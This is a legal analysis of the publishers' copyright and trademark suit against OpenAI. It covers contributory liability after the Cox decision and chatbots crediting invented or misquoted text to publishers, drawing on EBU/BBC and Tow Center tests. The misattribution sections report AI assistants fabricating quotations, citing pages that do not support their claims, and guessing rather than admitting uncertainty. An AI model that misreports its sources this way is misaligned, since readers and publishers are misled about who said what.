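A company is not contributorily liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them. Judge Stein had let the contributory claims against OpenAI proceed on that basis, which is no longer valid. He had also put off OpenAI's argument about lawful uses, but a plaintiff who argues that a service is tailored to infringement must now show that it has no substantial lawful use.

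Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to limiting liability to these two routes, but her view did not prevail. She would have kept a third route, for a company that knowingly and intentionally helps someone infringe. She thought Cox would still not be liable, because it knew which connection was involved but not which person had used it. OpenAI can know more, because it can link a request and its answer to an account, although a log that no employee reads may not count as knowledge.

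The Court had declined to review the vicarious claim, so its decision did not change the test for vicarious liability. Ochoa suggests the decision may still help defendants facing such claims.

### The AI cases since *Cox*

OpenAI soon used the decision, asking Judge Stein on 11 June 2026 to throw out the news companies' contributory claims (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). Two weeks later, The Times offered to drop its claim over users. It sought instead to add allegations that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied it with tools tailored to infringement.

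On 6 August Judge Stein dismissed with prejudice the claims by The Times and the Daily News papers over users' infringement. He did not let them add the new theories of inducement and tailoring against Microsoft, because both had been available before *Cox* and adding them so late would mean reopening discovery. According to an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim with prejudice for the models already in the litigation. He dismissed the part about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may bring it again.

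These orders are a bad sign for count four, but they do not decide it. The news companies gave up their claims over users, so Judge Stein never had to rule on whether OpenAI had induced anyone. Britannica's case is also at a much earlier stage, with no discovery to reopen, so the publishers could probably amend count four to allege inducement when the stay ends. They would then need facts to support the allegation. Microsoft (2026), in a brief asking Judge Stein to dismiss the authors' contributory claim against it, cites *Santora v. Hachette*, a July 2026 decision in which the same court dismissed an inducement claim because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged purposeful encouragement.

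The authors say that Microsoft built a supercomputer "tailored" to OpenAI's needs. Microsoft answers that tailoring a machine to train language models is different from tailoring it to infringe, because OpenAI could have trained models on the same machine with licensed or public-domain text. Microsoft's reading fits the wording of *Cox* well. It would also defeat an argument that ChatGPT is tailored to infringement merely because OpenAI designed it to answer the questions people take to encyclopedias.

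Two California rulings described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) are more encouraging for copyright owners. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors complained about scripts that the chip company NVIDIA allegedly gave customers for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA said its software toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge looked at the scripts alone and found it plausible that they had none. Britannica would struggle to find a part of ChatGPT with no lawful uses, because even the feature that fetches web pages can be used to check a date or find a link.

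In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The judge let his contributory claim proceed and distinguished Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. If other courts agree, Britannica could strengthen its position by sending OpenAI notices about particular articles. But the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action. Both California decisions also came at the pleading stage.

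A suit by Concord and other music publishers against Anthropic may provide another test. The publishers plead both forms of secondary liability for infringement by Claude's users. MLex, a legal news service, expects AI companies in such cases to compare themselves to the provider in *Cox*.

### A request for a whole article

Suppose a user who wants to read a Britannica article without subscribing asks ChatGPT for the full text and receives most of it, and assume that this is not fair use. The publishers can rely on count two alone if OpenAI made the copy, but they need count three or four if the user made it.

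On count three, the publishers should be able to prove that OpenAI had the right and ability to supervise its users, because it could have refused the request or blocked the answer. Proving that OpenAI benefited financially from the infringement is harder. A subscriber's monthly payment would have been the same if ChatGPT had refused, and one successful request does not show that copied articles attract customers. The claim would be much stronger with evidence that many people subscribed to ChatGPT to avoid paying Britannica.

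Count four would have had a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss when the publishers filed it. They could argue that publicity about copied answers gave OpenAI reason to know about the copying, and that OpenAI materially contributed to it because ChatGPT wrote the article. After *Cox*, those facts are not enough. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, which is evidence against inducement. The result would probably change if OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as a free way to read subscription encyclopedias.

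The publishers might also find conversations in which ChatGPT supplied half an article and offered, unprompted, to continue. They could call that offer a specific act of encouragement. OpenAI would answer that a model's automatic offer does not show what the company intended. No ruling in the MDL has addressed this point.

### Whether OpenAI resembles an internet provider

Cox carried data between its subscribers and the rest of the internet, and the pirated songs came from other people's computers. The Supreme Court stressed that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their connections and cannot directly control that use.

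OpenAI's role is different because its systems receive the request and its model generates the answer. If the answer copies Britannica, the text came from OpenAI's training data or from a page that OpenAI's software fetched, and the user may have supplied only a title.

The rules Congress wrote for online services do not fit ChatGPT well either. Ochoa lists four kinds of activity that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects from liability: carrying data, caching it, hosting what users post, and providing search tools or links. Showing a link may fall under the last, but writing out the linked article does not obviously fall under any of them.

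Yet these differences are not enough to sustain count four, because under *Cox* liability depends on what the provider intended, and a company can be closely involved in an answer without intending users to infringe. They matter more in deciding who made the copy. The cable company in *Cartoon Network* recorded whatever programme the customer picked, whereas ChatGPT determines, word by word, how much of Britannica's article to repeat. In the Ziff Davis case, Judge Stein accepted at the pleading stage that OpenAI's models create copies and provide them to users, and noted the allegation that OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of the output to users. If he takes the same view of Britannica's examples, OpenAI is the direct infringer for any answer that copies protected expression without a fair use defence, and the publishers would not need either secondary count for that answer.

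## How chatbots come to credit the wrong source, and whom readers blame

The trademark claim in count five depends partly on whether, and how often, ChatGPT credits the publishers with text they did not write. In the complaint, as Reed Smith quotes it, the publishers allege that ChatGPT "sometimes" invents text and "wrongly attributes that text to Plaintiffs using Plaintiffs' trademarks". The quoted passage gives no rate, and the specific answers reporters have described from the complaint are examples of copying, not invention.

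One of them, the list of quotations about the Hamilton–Burr duel, does show how ChatGPT can use Britannica's name. Angelo reported that ChatGPT added a remark that Britannica had fact-checked the article, which may well have been true. If ChatGPT had added the same remark to a list containing an invented quotation, the publishers would have a clear example of what they are complaining about.

### Credit from memory

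ChatGPT can write "according to Britannica" without fetching any page. Its training text presumably includes many sentences where that phrase introduces a date, a definition or a short biography. When a user asks for one of these, the phrase is a likely opening, and the model continues with words that are likely to follow it, without checking them against an article.

If a user asks what Britannica says about the pistols in the duel, the model might answer that, according to Britannica, they belonged to Hamilton's brother-in-law, John Barker Church. Church did own them, but the credit is false if Britannica's article never mentions that. If the model names the wrong owner, both the claim and the credit are false. Mentioning Britannica in the question probably makes either mistake more likely, because it prompts the model to credit Britannica in its answer.

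A more cautious model would reply that it does not know what Britannica says, but models often guess instead. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of chatbots by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), quotes an explanation from OpenAI's own research. Kalai and colleagues argued that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right still scores higher on average by guessing. The researchers suggested changing the tests so that they do not penalise uncertainty. In the broadcasters' test, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

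The publishers also allege that OpenAI knows ChatGPT falsely attributes content to them. The research helps them show that OpenAI understood the general problem, but it is not evidence that anyone there knew of a particular false attribution to Britannica.

### Credit from a web page

Retrieval gives the model a real page to work from, but the credit can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, explains that ChatGPT may send narrower search queries after it has reviewed the first results. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers who build on its models, lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. By default, the answers cite web addresses found in the search results. A citation therefore does not prove that the model opened the page, or that the page supports the sentence beside it. (The guide covers OpenAI's developer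 service, and the ChatGPT app may differ in detail.)

Sometimes the cited page is correct and the model misreports it. In one of the EBU and BBC examples, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited page correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

In other cases, the cited page doesn't contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the numbers it gave were in neither of the sources it cited. SRF could not tell where the numbers came from, but the model may have produced them from memory and added the links afterwards. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

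The two routes leave different evidence. If ChatGPT links to a Britannica article, the publishers can check the answer against it, but they would need the version that was online when ChatGPT answered. Britannica revises its articles, so a mismatch today may only mean that an editor has changed the page. If the credit came from memory, there is no link to follow, and the publishers would have to show that the statement appears nowhere in what they have published. That is fairly easy for an invented quotation and harder for a loose paraphrase.

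### What ChatGPT puts on the screen

When ChatGPT answers from memory, it normally credits a source just by naming it in a sentence. When it searches the web, its answer can include citations. According to OpenAI's help page, readers can select a citation to open the source, or point at it in a desktop browser to see a preview. There may also be a "Sources" button, which has publishers' logos on it in OpenAI's illustration.

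OpenAI says that button shows readers the sources that the answer cites and "other relevant links". Britannica could therefore appear in the list for an answer that took nothing from its website. The broadcasters found an extreme case with Perplexity. When asked about the Gulf of America name change, it listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

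Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the sources button sometimes moves into a three-dot menu. Readers then see fewer logos, which are part of the display the publishers object to. They are also less likely to open the list and notice that a source does not match the answer.

OpenAI warns on the help page that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises readers to open the source and check. The advice is sensible, but readers who never visit the page won't see it. The warning also makes it difficult for OpenAI to say it was unaware of the risk.

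### How often the credit is wrong

The best measurements of chatbots' sourcing problems concern news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers, and the EBU and BBC report that 31% had a significant sourcing problem. The rate was 24% for ChatGPT (roughly 160 of its 678 answers), 72% for Gemini, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

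The journalists also counted answers that gave no source and answers whose claims about their sources nobody could verify, so this does not mean that ChatGPT named the wrong source in a quarter of its answers.

The study's figure for direct quotations is closer to what Britannica alleges. Of the 1,053 answers that contained one, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. That is about 126 answers, or just under 5% of the whole sample. Some of these quotations were inventions, and others were real ones with the wording changed. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported a similar figure from an earlier BBC test of the same four assistants: 13% of the quotations they took from BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article. (That percentage is of quotations, not of answers.)

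The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a different test in February 2025. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across all the tools, more than 60% of the answers were incorrect. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the Columbia Journalism Review.

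An answer that named the right publisher but gave the wrong link counted as partially incorrect, so ChatGPT may have named the wrong publisher fewer than 134 times. The researchers ran each query only once and acknowledged that the task may not reflect how people use these tools.

The Tow Center took text from publishers' articles and checked whether chatbots credited the right publisher, whereas Britannica complains of being credited with words it did not write. Both problems occur when a chatbot names the wrong publisher, because one publisher loses credit for its article and another receives it.

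A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside their study treats invented links, inaccurate claims about sources and wrong credit for republished articles as separate errors. The table gives examples from the tests, with the false impression each might leave.

| Error | Example | What a reader might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| A statement credited to a publisher that did not make it | Perplexity credited the German news programme Tagesschau with describing Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the page it cited did not contain this | Tagesschau described Orbán that way |
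| An invented quotation | Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson and cited a BBC article, but the BBC could not find the words there or anywhere else | The spokesperson said it and the BBC reported it |
| A link to a page that does not exist | ChatGPT produced such links in tests by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP | The publisher had the page and took it down |
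| A republished article credited to the republisher | ChatGPT cited Yahoo News for an article by USA Today | Yahoo News is the original source |

The Tagesschau answer most closely matches the publishers' allegation about invented text. A broken link to Britannica's website would annoy a reader but would not by itself attribute false information to Britannica.

None of these tests included Britannica or Merriam-Webster, and the results for news may not carry over to reference works. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU and BBC found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Most questions about the Hamilton–Burr duel are more like the World Cup one, because the facts are simple and do not change from week to week. The broadcasters also told the assistants to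 use the broadcasters' own material where possible. This probably led the assistants to name the broadcasters more often than in ordinary use, and so created more chances to credit them wrongly.

The figures are also old, because the broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and OpenAI's help page now refers to GPT-5.6. Newer models may do much better, although the BBC's own results showed uneven progress. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, but ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve.

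The publishers could obtain a much better figure once discovery begins in their case. They could search a sample of ChatGPT's logs for answers that name them, compare each with the article as it stood that day, and count the false credits. Even a low rate could produce many errors, since OpenAI told CJR in early 2025 that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. But it is unclear how many answers mention Britannica at all. When Radio-Canada counted the sources in ChatGPT's answers for the broadcasters' study, 58% of the 108 were Wikipedia. (Its parent company is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, which may have affected the mix.)

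A licence might not have prevented wrong attributions either. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, has a content deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts in the Tow Center's test.

### Whom readers blame

Many people hold a publisher at least partly responsible for an AI system's mistake. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* quotes a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK. In the survey, 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules. But 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error. On a separate measure, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should bear responsibility for errors in AI-generated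 news.

The last two figures differ by 12 points, which suggests that the answer depends a good deal on how the BBC worded the question. On either measure, most people did not say the publisher was responsible. The BBC also found that 42% of UK adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Those respondents were predicting their own reaction, and Americans who use an encyclopedia may react differently from British people thinking about the news.

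False designation of origin concerns confusion about who produced or approved a text, and readers can blame a source without being confused about that. Someone may think the BBC should police the use of its name while knowing that a chatbot wrote the summary. The finding about lost trust is more relevant to dilution by tarnishment, because that claim is about reputation.

There is less evidence on whether a familiar name makes a chatbot's answer more believable. CJR quotes the BBC as saying that when assistants cite trusted brands, audiences are more likely to trust the answer, "even if it's incorrect". This is plausible, but the BBC has an interest in making the claim, and CJR mentions no experiment behind it. Older research on persuasion supports the general idea. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported that students changed their opinions more after reading an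 article if it carried the name of a source they trusted, although the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

Britannica's name might have the same effect in ChatGPT, or it might add little because many people already trust the chatbot. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. An experiment could test this by showing one group an incorrect answer credited to Britannica and another group the same answer without the name.

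## Invented text credited to Britannica

To win the false designation part of count five, under 15 U.S.C. § 1125(a)(1), the publishers must prove that they own valid marks, that OpenAI used them in commerce without their consent, and that the use is likely to confuse users about who produced or approved the text, or about whether the companies are affiliated. So a wrong fact credited to Britannica does not automatically violate trademark law.

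The plaintiffs allege in their complaint, as Reed Smith quotes it, that users believe the text ChatGPT makes up is "sourced from, associated with, sponsored by, or approved by Plaintiffs". CNN used nearly identical wording when it sued Perplexity in May 2026.

It is not yet clear how OpenAI will answer the trademark count, which its public statement did not address. OpenAI contested trademark dilution claims in the Ziff Davis case, and Judge Stein accepted that such claims can be viable, according to Sookman. But dilution doesn't require confusion, so that ruling leaves open the main question about false designation. Most of the known objections come from Cohere and Perplexity, which face similar claims from news publishers. OpenAI has made one of these objections, about warnings, in a defamation case.

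The publishers should have little trouble showing that they own the marks, except for "Webster's" on its own. Courts have long treated that word as a generic name for a dictionary, and in 1994 the federal appeals court in New York threw out a verdict that Merriam-Webster had won against Random House over a rival Webster's dictionary. Merriam-Webster would therefore have a much weaker claim if ChatGPT credited an invented definition to "Webster's" than if it credited the definition to "Merriam-Webster".

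Each publisher also needs examples that involve its own mark. When The New York Times sued Perplexity, it described invented text credited to Wirecutter, its product-review site, and to The Athletic, its sports site. Perplexity (2026) argued that the newspaper's own trademark claim had a "fatal flaw", because the complaint contained no invented text credited to The New York Times. OpenAI could make the same argument against Britannica if the only good examples involved Merriam-Webster.

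### False advertising, defamation and plagiarism

This claim most closely resembles false advertising. The next clause of the same statute, § 1125(a)(1)(B), covers false statements about a product's nature or quality in "commercial advertising or promotion". In *Fashion Boutique v. Fendi* (2002), staff at a Fendi shop had told some customers that a New Jersey boutique sold inferior goods. The New York appeals court held that such scattered remarks were not advertising, which requires an organised effort to reach the relevant market. A ChatGPT answer to one user doesn't look like advertising either. The publishers would have a better argument if OpenAI used a false Britannica quotation in a promotional video.

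Defamation is a state-law claim over a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the plaintiff must show that the defendant was at fault. It is a poor fit for a wrong date credited to Britannica, because New York courts have generally held that accusing a professional of a single mistake is not defamatory unless the accusation causes a provable financial loss. The publishers can win a false designation claim without showing fault or that the invented text makes them look bad, because even an accurate, well-written invented sentence could mislead readers about who wrote it.

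The publishers complain that OpenAI presents its own text as theirs, which lawyers call "passing off". Plagiarism is the opposite, presenting someone else's work as your own. It is not a legal claim in itself, but lawyers call the trademark version "reverse passing off". The Supreme Court has sharply limited claims for reverse passing off, so Britannica needs to distinguish its claim from those.

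### The ruling in *Advance Local v. Cohere*

The most useful decision for the publishers comes from a suit by 14 news and magazine publishers against Cohere. Judge McMahon refused to dismiss their trademark claims on 13 November 2025 (*Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, McMahon, 2025). In *Cited and Indicted* (2025), the law firm Thompson Coburn called this the most novel aspect of the case.

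Cohere sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses. Users can switch its retrieval feature on or off. The publishers allege in their complaint that when a user asks for a particular article with retrieval off, Command "will often hallucinate an answer, completely manufacturing the text of the requested article". They say the invented article then appears under the publisher's mark.

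Cohere argued that it had not used the marks in commerce, that the publishers had not plausibly alleged confusion, and that it had named the publishers only to identify the articles its users asked for. Judge McMahon rejected all three arguments at that stage. She called the allegation "a classic passing-off claim".

The plaintiffs in *Cohere* sued for infringement of registered marks as well as false designation of origin, whereas Britannica has pleaded only false designation and dilution. This difference hardly limits the ruling's usefulness, because the same standard governs infringement and false designation. A more important limit is that Judge McMahon was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she did not find that Command had confused anyone.

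The Supreme Court's later decision in *Cox* undercut her ruling on contributory copyright infringement, but it did not affect her trademark reasoning.

### Whether an answer is "use in commerce"

Cohere's first argument was that customers buy access to its models, not individual answers, and that only one user sees each answer. Under the Lanham Act, a mark for services is in use in commerce when someone uses or displays it "in the sale or advertising of services". Cohere argued that a name inside a private answer is not used or displayed in selling or advertising its service.

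Judge McMahon asked more broadly whether consumers saw the mark in connection with a commercial transaction, a test she took from *Kelly-Brown v. Winfrey* (2013). She thought they plausibly did, because the marks appeared in Command's free online trial, which Cohere ran to attract paying customers. She also accepted the argument that a publisher may lose business because a user who trusts a false credit may not visit its website.

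The leading appeals decision on what counts as using a mark in commerce is *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009). Google had sold the name of Rescuecom, a computer-repair company, as a search keyword, so a rival's advertisement could appear when someone searched for that name. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought Google had not used the mark in commerce. The federal appeals court in New York revived it because Google had offered the name to advertisers and charged them for it. The court also rejected the argument that a company is exempt from the Lanham Act merely because it uses a mark inside its own software.

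*Rescuecom* partly supports Britannica. OpenAI's use of the name is more visible than Google's was, because ChatGPT shows users the name as the source of a statement. But Google earned money from selling Rescuecom's name, while OpenAI charges nothing extra for an answer that mentions Britannica. The appeals court also decided only whether Google had used the mark, and left open whether anyone was likely to be confused.

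In April 2026, Perplexity asked a Manhattan judge to dismiss the Times's claims, arguing that *Cohere* should be limited to advertising. Cohere had displayed publishers' marks in a free trial meant to win customers, Perplexity said, while the Times had not alleged that Perplexity used its marks in any advertising. This distinction may not help OpenAI much. ChatGPT has free and paid versions, and Piracy Monitor reports that the publishers describe its answers as clickbait for selling subscriptions. That argument is close to the free-trial theory that worked against Cohere.

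An answer to a user who already pays is a little harder to describe as advertising, but the publishers can say that it is the service itself. The appeals court has read "services" broadly, holding in *United We Stand America* (1997) that the word covered the work of a political organisation that sold nothing. OpenAI will probably not defeat count five on this premise.

### Naming a source, and the eleven factors

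Anyone may use a mark to refer to its owner, which is called nominative use. A teacher can write "Britannica says" without a licence, and so can ChatGPT. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), its brief against CNN, relies heavily on nominative use. Perplexity argues that it cannot cite a CNN article without writing "CNN", that it shows the name only as a small link after a fact, and that a link does not suggest CNN endorses the answer.

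The federal appeals court in New York explained how to judge such cases in *ISC2 v. Security University* (2016). ISC2 certifies computer-security professionals and owns the mark "CISSP". Security University, a training school, advertised one of its instructors as a "Master CISSP". The trial judge ruled for the school, but the appeals court sent the case back. It held that judges must decide whether confusion is likely, using the eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961) and three more designed for nominative use. It also held that nominative use is not a separate defence that excuses confusion.

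The table applies the eleven factors to an invented quotation that ChatGPT credits to Britannica. No court has done this, so the assessments are estimates.

| Factor | Application to the invented quotation | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Britannica has used the name for more than 250 years | Publishers |
| Similarity of the marks | The names are identical, as they are whenever someone refers to Britannica | Publishers, slightly |
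| Closeness of the products | Both answer factual questions | Publishers |
| Chance that the owner enters the other's market | Britannica already offers a chatbot on its website | Publishers |
| Actual confusion | The publishers would need evidence from users or a survey | Neither yet |
| Bad faith | The publishers allege that OpenAI knows about false credits; OpenAI can point to its warnings | Unclear |
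| Quality of the defendant's product | Invented text is harder to notice in an answer that is otherwise good | Publishers, slightly |
| Sophistication of users | They range from schoolchildren to specialists | Publishers, slightly |
| Need to use the mark | ChatGPT does not need Britannica's name to present words Britannica never wrote | Publishers |
| Use of no more than necessary | A plain name in a sentence is the minimum, though a logo is not | OpenAI |
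| Suggestion of sponsorship or endorsement | The credit is false but does not mention a partnership | Disputed |

The parties would probably fight hardest over the last factor. Perplexity quotes it as whether the defendant did anything to suggest sponsorship or endorsement. But the appeals court goes on to explain, in the same sentence, that this means whether the defendant's words reflect the true relationship between the two sides' products. An invented quotation misstates that relationship even if no reader thinks Britannica and OpenAI have signed a deal.

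Cohere argued that a false credit is still nominative use, because the name identifies a publisher whether or not the credit is right. The publishers replied that by this logic anyone could use the Chanel name to "identify" handbags that Chanel never made. Judge McMahon agreed with the publishers and doubted that the nominative use doctrine applied to invented articles, but she left the final decision for later.

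Her treatment of the *Polaroid* factors is less convincing. She reasoned that a court need not work through them when the marks are identical. That makes sense when a rival puts a copied name on its own shoes. But in nominative use the marks are always identical, and *ISC2* requires the full analysis. She also gave other reasons for finding confusion plausible, so the ruling does not depend on skipping the factors.

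### What users are confused about

ChatGPT users know that ChatGPT writes the answers. If an answer contains an invented Britannica quotation, they wrongly believe that ChatGPT is reporting Britannica's words. OpenAI could describe the invented quotation as a false statement about Britannica, not as a source of confusion about who produces or approves ChatGPT's answers. Few lawyers would say that a newspaper infringes a trademark when it misquotes an encyclopedia.

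The complaint is open to this objection because it alleges that users believe the text is "factually correct, complete, and authoritative". For false designation, users must be mistaken about Britannica's role as well as about the facts, so the publishers add that users trust the text because they believe Britannica is connected with it.

This was a smaller problem in *Cohere*. When a user asks for a magazine article and receives several invented paragraphs under the magazine's name, the result looks like the magazine's product. One invented date after "according to Britannica" looks much more like a misquotation. *Cohere* does not settle how a court should treat such a date, and I expect OpenAI to emphasize the difference.

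In *King v. Innovation Books* (1992), Stephen King objected to the credits of *The Lawnmower Man*, a film that took one scene from his short story and invented most of the rest. The New York appeals court upheld an order against calling it "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", because he had no part in making the film. But it allowed the credit "based upon" his story, which it considered accurate enough. The ruling suggests, by analogy, that ChatGPT can say it drew on a Britannica article when it did, even if it added material of its own. OpenAI would have a much weaker defense if ChatGPT called the added material Britannica's.

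Judge McMahon thought user confusion was more plausible because publishers had announced that they were licensing their work to other AI companies. OpenAI also has such deals, so a ChatGPT user who has heard about them might reasonably assume that Britannica has one and has approved the way its name appears, although the plaintiffs say OpenAI turned them away.

To win at trial, the publishers would probably commission a survey. Researchers could show one group an answer that credits an invented passage to Britannica and another group the same answer with the passage credited to a made-up encyclopedia, then ask both who wrote or approved the passage. The difference between the groups would estimate the confusion that Britannica's name causes. Courts have often accepted a difference of around 15 percentage points or more as support for a claim. The wording of the questions would matter a great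 deal, because many people might say that Britannica wrote the quoted words and very few that it approved ChatGPT's answer.

### *Dastar* and the author of a text

OpenAI might argue that trademark law does not cover claims about who wrote a text. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), Dastar had copied an old television series about the Second World War, edited it, and sold the result as its own without crediting the original. Fox had let the copyright in the series lapse, so it relied on the Lanham Act. The Supreme Court ruled for Dastar, holding that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods for sale, not the author of the ideas or words they contain.

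Read broadly, this would be a serious problem for Britannica, because if origin never means authorship, a mistake about who wrote a paragraph cannot be a mistake about its origin. Cohere made a version of this argument when it said trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as Command's answers.

Judge McMahon read *Dastar* more narrowly. Fox's complaint was reverse passing off, because Dastar had sold Fox's work as its own. She found nothing in the decision that bars a claim of ordinary passing off, in which the defendant puts the plaintiff's name on something the plaintiff did not make.

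Her reading seems right, but it leaves a difficulty about the word "origin". The publishers can largely avoid it by relying on the statute's further prohibition of confusion about "sponsorship, or approval". The Supreme Court recognised in *Dastar* that crediting a creator could also bring liability if the credit implied that the creator had approved the copy.

The practical concerns behind *Dastar* also apply less strongly here. The Court did not want to force producers to trace everyone who had contributed to a work, or to let trademark law revive expired copyrights. Britannica is not asking for credit, and OpenAI could comply by leaving Britannica's name off text that Britannica did not write, without working out who should be credited instead.

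A free-speech defence is also possible, and Perplexity has mentioned one in its case with the Times. The usual test, from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), protects the use of a name in an expressive work if the name is relevant to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about its source or content. The Supreme Court held in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) that the test does not apply to a company that uses the name as a brand for its own goods. ChatGPT does not call itself Britannica, so OpenAI might qualify for the test. It could still fail the test, because telling users that Britannica wrote an invented passage would explicitly mislead them about its source.

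### Whether warnings prevent confusion

ChatGPT has long displayed a short notice near the message box that it can make mistakes. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable user who sees the notice will not assume a Britannica quotation is genuine.

OpenAI has used its warnings in this way before. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the warnings and partly because the journalist had checked the claim and did not believe it. But defamation depends on whether a reader would take a statement as fact, while false designation depends on whether people are likely to be confused about a product's source or approval. One journalist's scepticism would not show that most ChatGPT users are equally careful.

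Courts in New York tend to be wary of disclaimers in trademark cases. In *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987), the appeals court considered advertisements whose use of HBO's name might suggest that the two television services had merged. It noted research finding that disclaimers are often ineffective, and held that a defendant who has already infringed must produce evidence that a disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion. If a court first found the credits confusing, OpenAI might therefore have to test its notice on users.

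The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is also too general to warn readers about invented quotations credited to another company. Some readers may even ignore the notice because of the company's name, since a quotation from an encyclopedia looks like something ChatGPT has already checked.

A specific warning inside the answer would be much better. In CNN's case, a user asked Perplexity for quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal, and got nonsense with a citation to CNN. According to Perplexity, the answer included a warning that the quotations appeared to be "garbled or mistranscribed" and that the user should not blame CNN. Anyone who read that would be unlikely to think CNN had endorsed the quotations. As an intermediate option, Reed Smith advises developers to consider wording that separates AI-generated summaries from content a publisher has endorsed.

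### The suits against Perplexity

The cases against Perplexity may produce the next rulings on these questions. The New York Post and Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, won an early decision in August 2025, but it concerned only whether they could sue Perplexity in New York, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). The judge did not decide whether their false designation claim was sound.

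The Times's case is before another Manhattan judge, Loretta Preska. The newspaper's two examples are closer to what Britannica alleges than a broken link or an unclear citation. In one, Perplexity allegedly said Wirecutter had praised a product when it had not. In the other, Perplexity allegedly credited The Athletic with made-up content, including outcomes that were not in the cited article.

On 17 April 2026, Perplexity asked Judge Preska to dismiss the trademark claims. It said that without examples in context, it could not tell how invented text was produced or whether someone had manipulated the system to produce it. Asking for that context is fair in a trademark case, because the layout of an answer and the wording of the prompt can change what a user believes. The Times and the Chicago Tribune, which had also sued, opposed the motion in May, according to Law360's *The New York Times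 Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), a running record of the case. Perplexity's brief against CNN, filed with the same judge on 21 August, cited no ruling on the earlier motion.

CNN's case includes a more conventional claim of false affiliation. When asked about Comet Plus, Perplexity's news subscription bundle, the answer engine named CNN as a launch partner. Perplexity says this was accurate because the companies had agreed terms in October 2025, although they later ended the arrangement. Judge Preska could accept that defence without deciding whether an invented quotation suggests affiliation, so her view of the Arteta answer would be more useful to Britannica.

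It is unsettled how early a judge can resolve a nominative use argument in these cases. Perplexity cites decisions by Manhattan judges who accepted the argument before discovery, including one in which Weight Watchers sued over a rival's comparative advertisements, but Judge McMahon preferred to wait for evidence. The difference may be due to what the defendants said, since a judge can approve accurate references from the complaint alone more easily than allegedly invented articles. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* quotes a lawyer named Kramarsky, who called the Times's complaint about false facts under its name "a pretty good claim".

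### Four answers about the duel

Suppose ChatGPT explains why Burr challenged Hamilton and adds a quotation that it attributes to Britannica but that Britannica never published. The publishers have a good chance of getting this claim past a motion to dismiss if Judge Stein follows *Cohere*, because ChatGPT shows Britannica's name to a customer, who would naturally think that Britannica wrote the words. Nominative use is a weak defence because the attribution is false. OpenAI's best answer is that a single sentence is a misquotation, not a product passed off as Britannica's. The claim would be stronger if the invented passage ran to several paragraphs, and weaker if the publishers could find only a handful of such answers.

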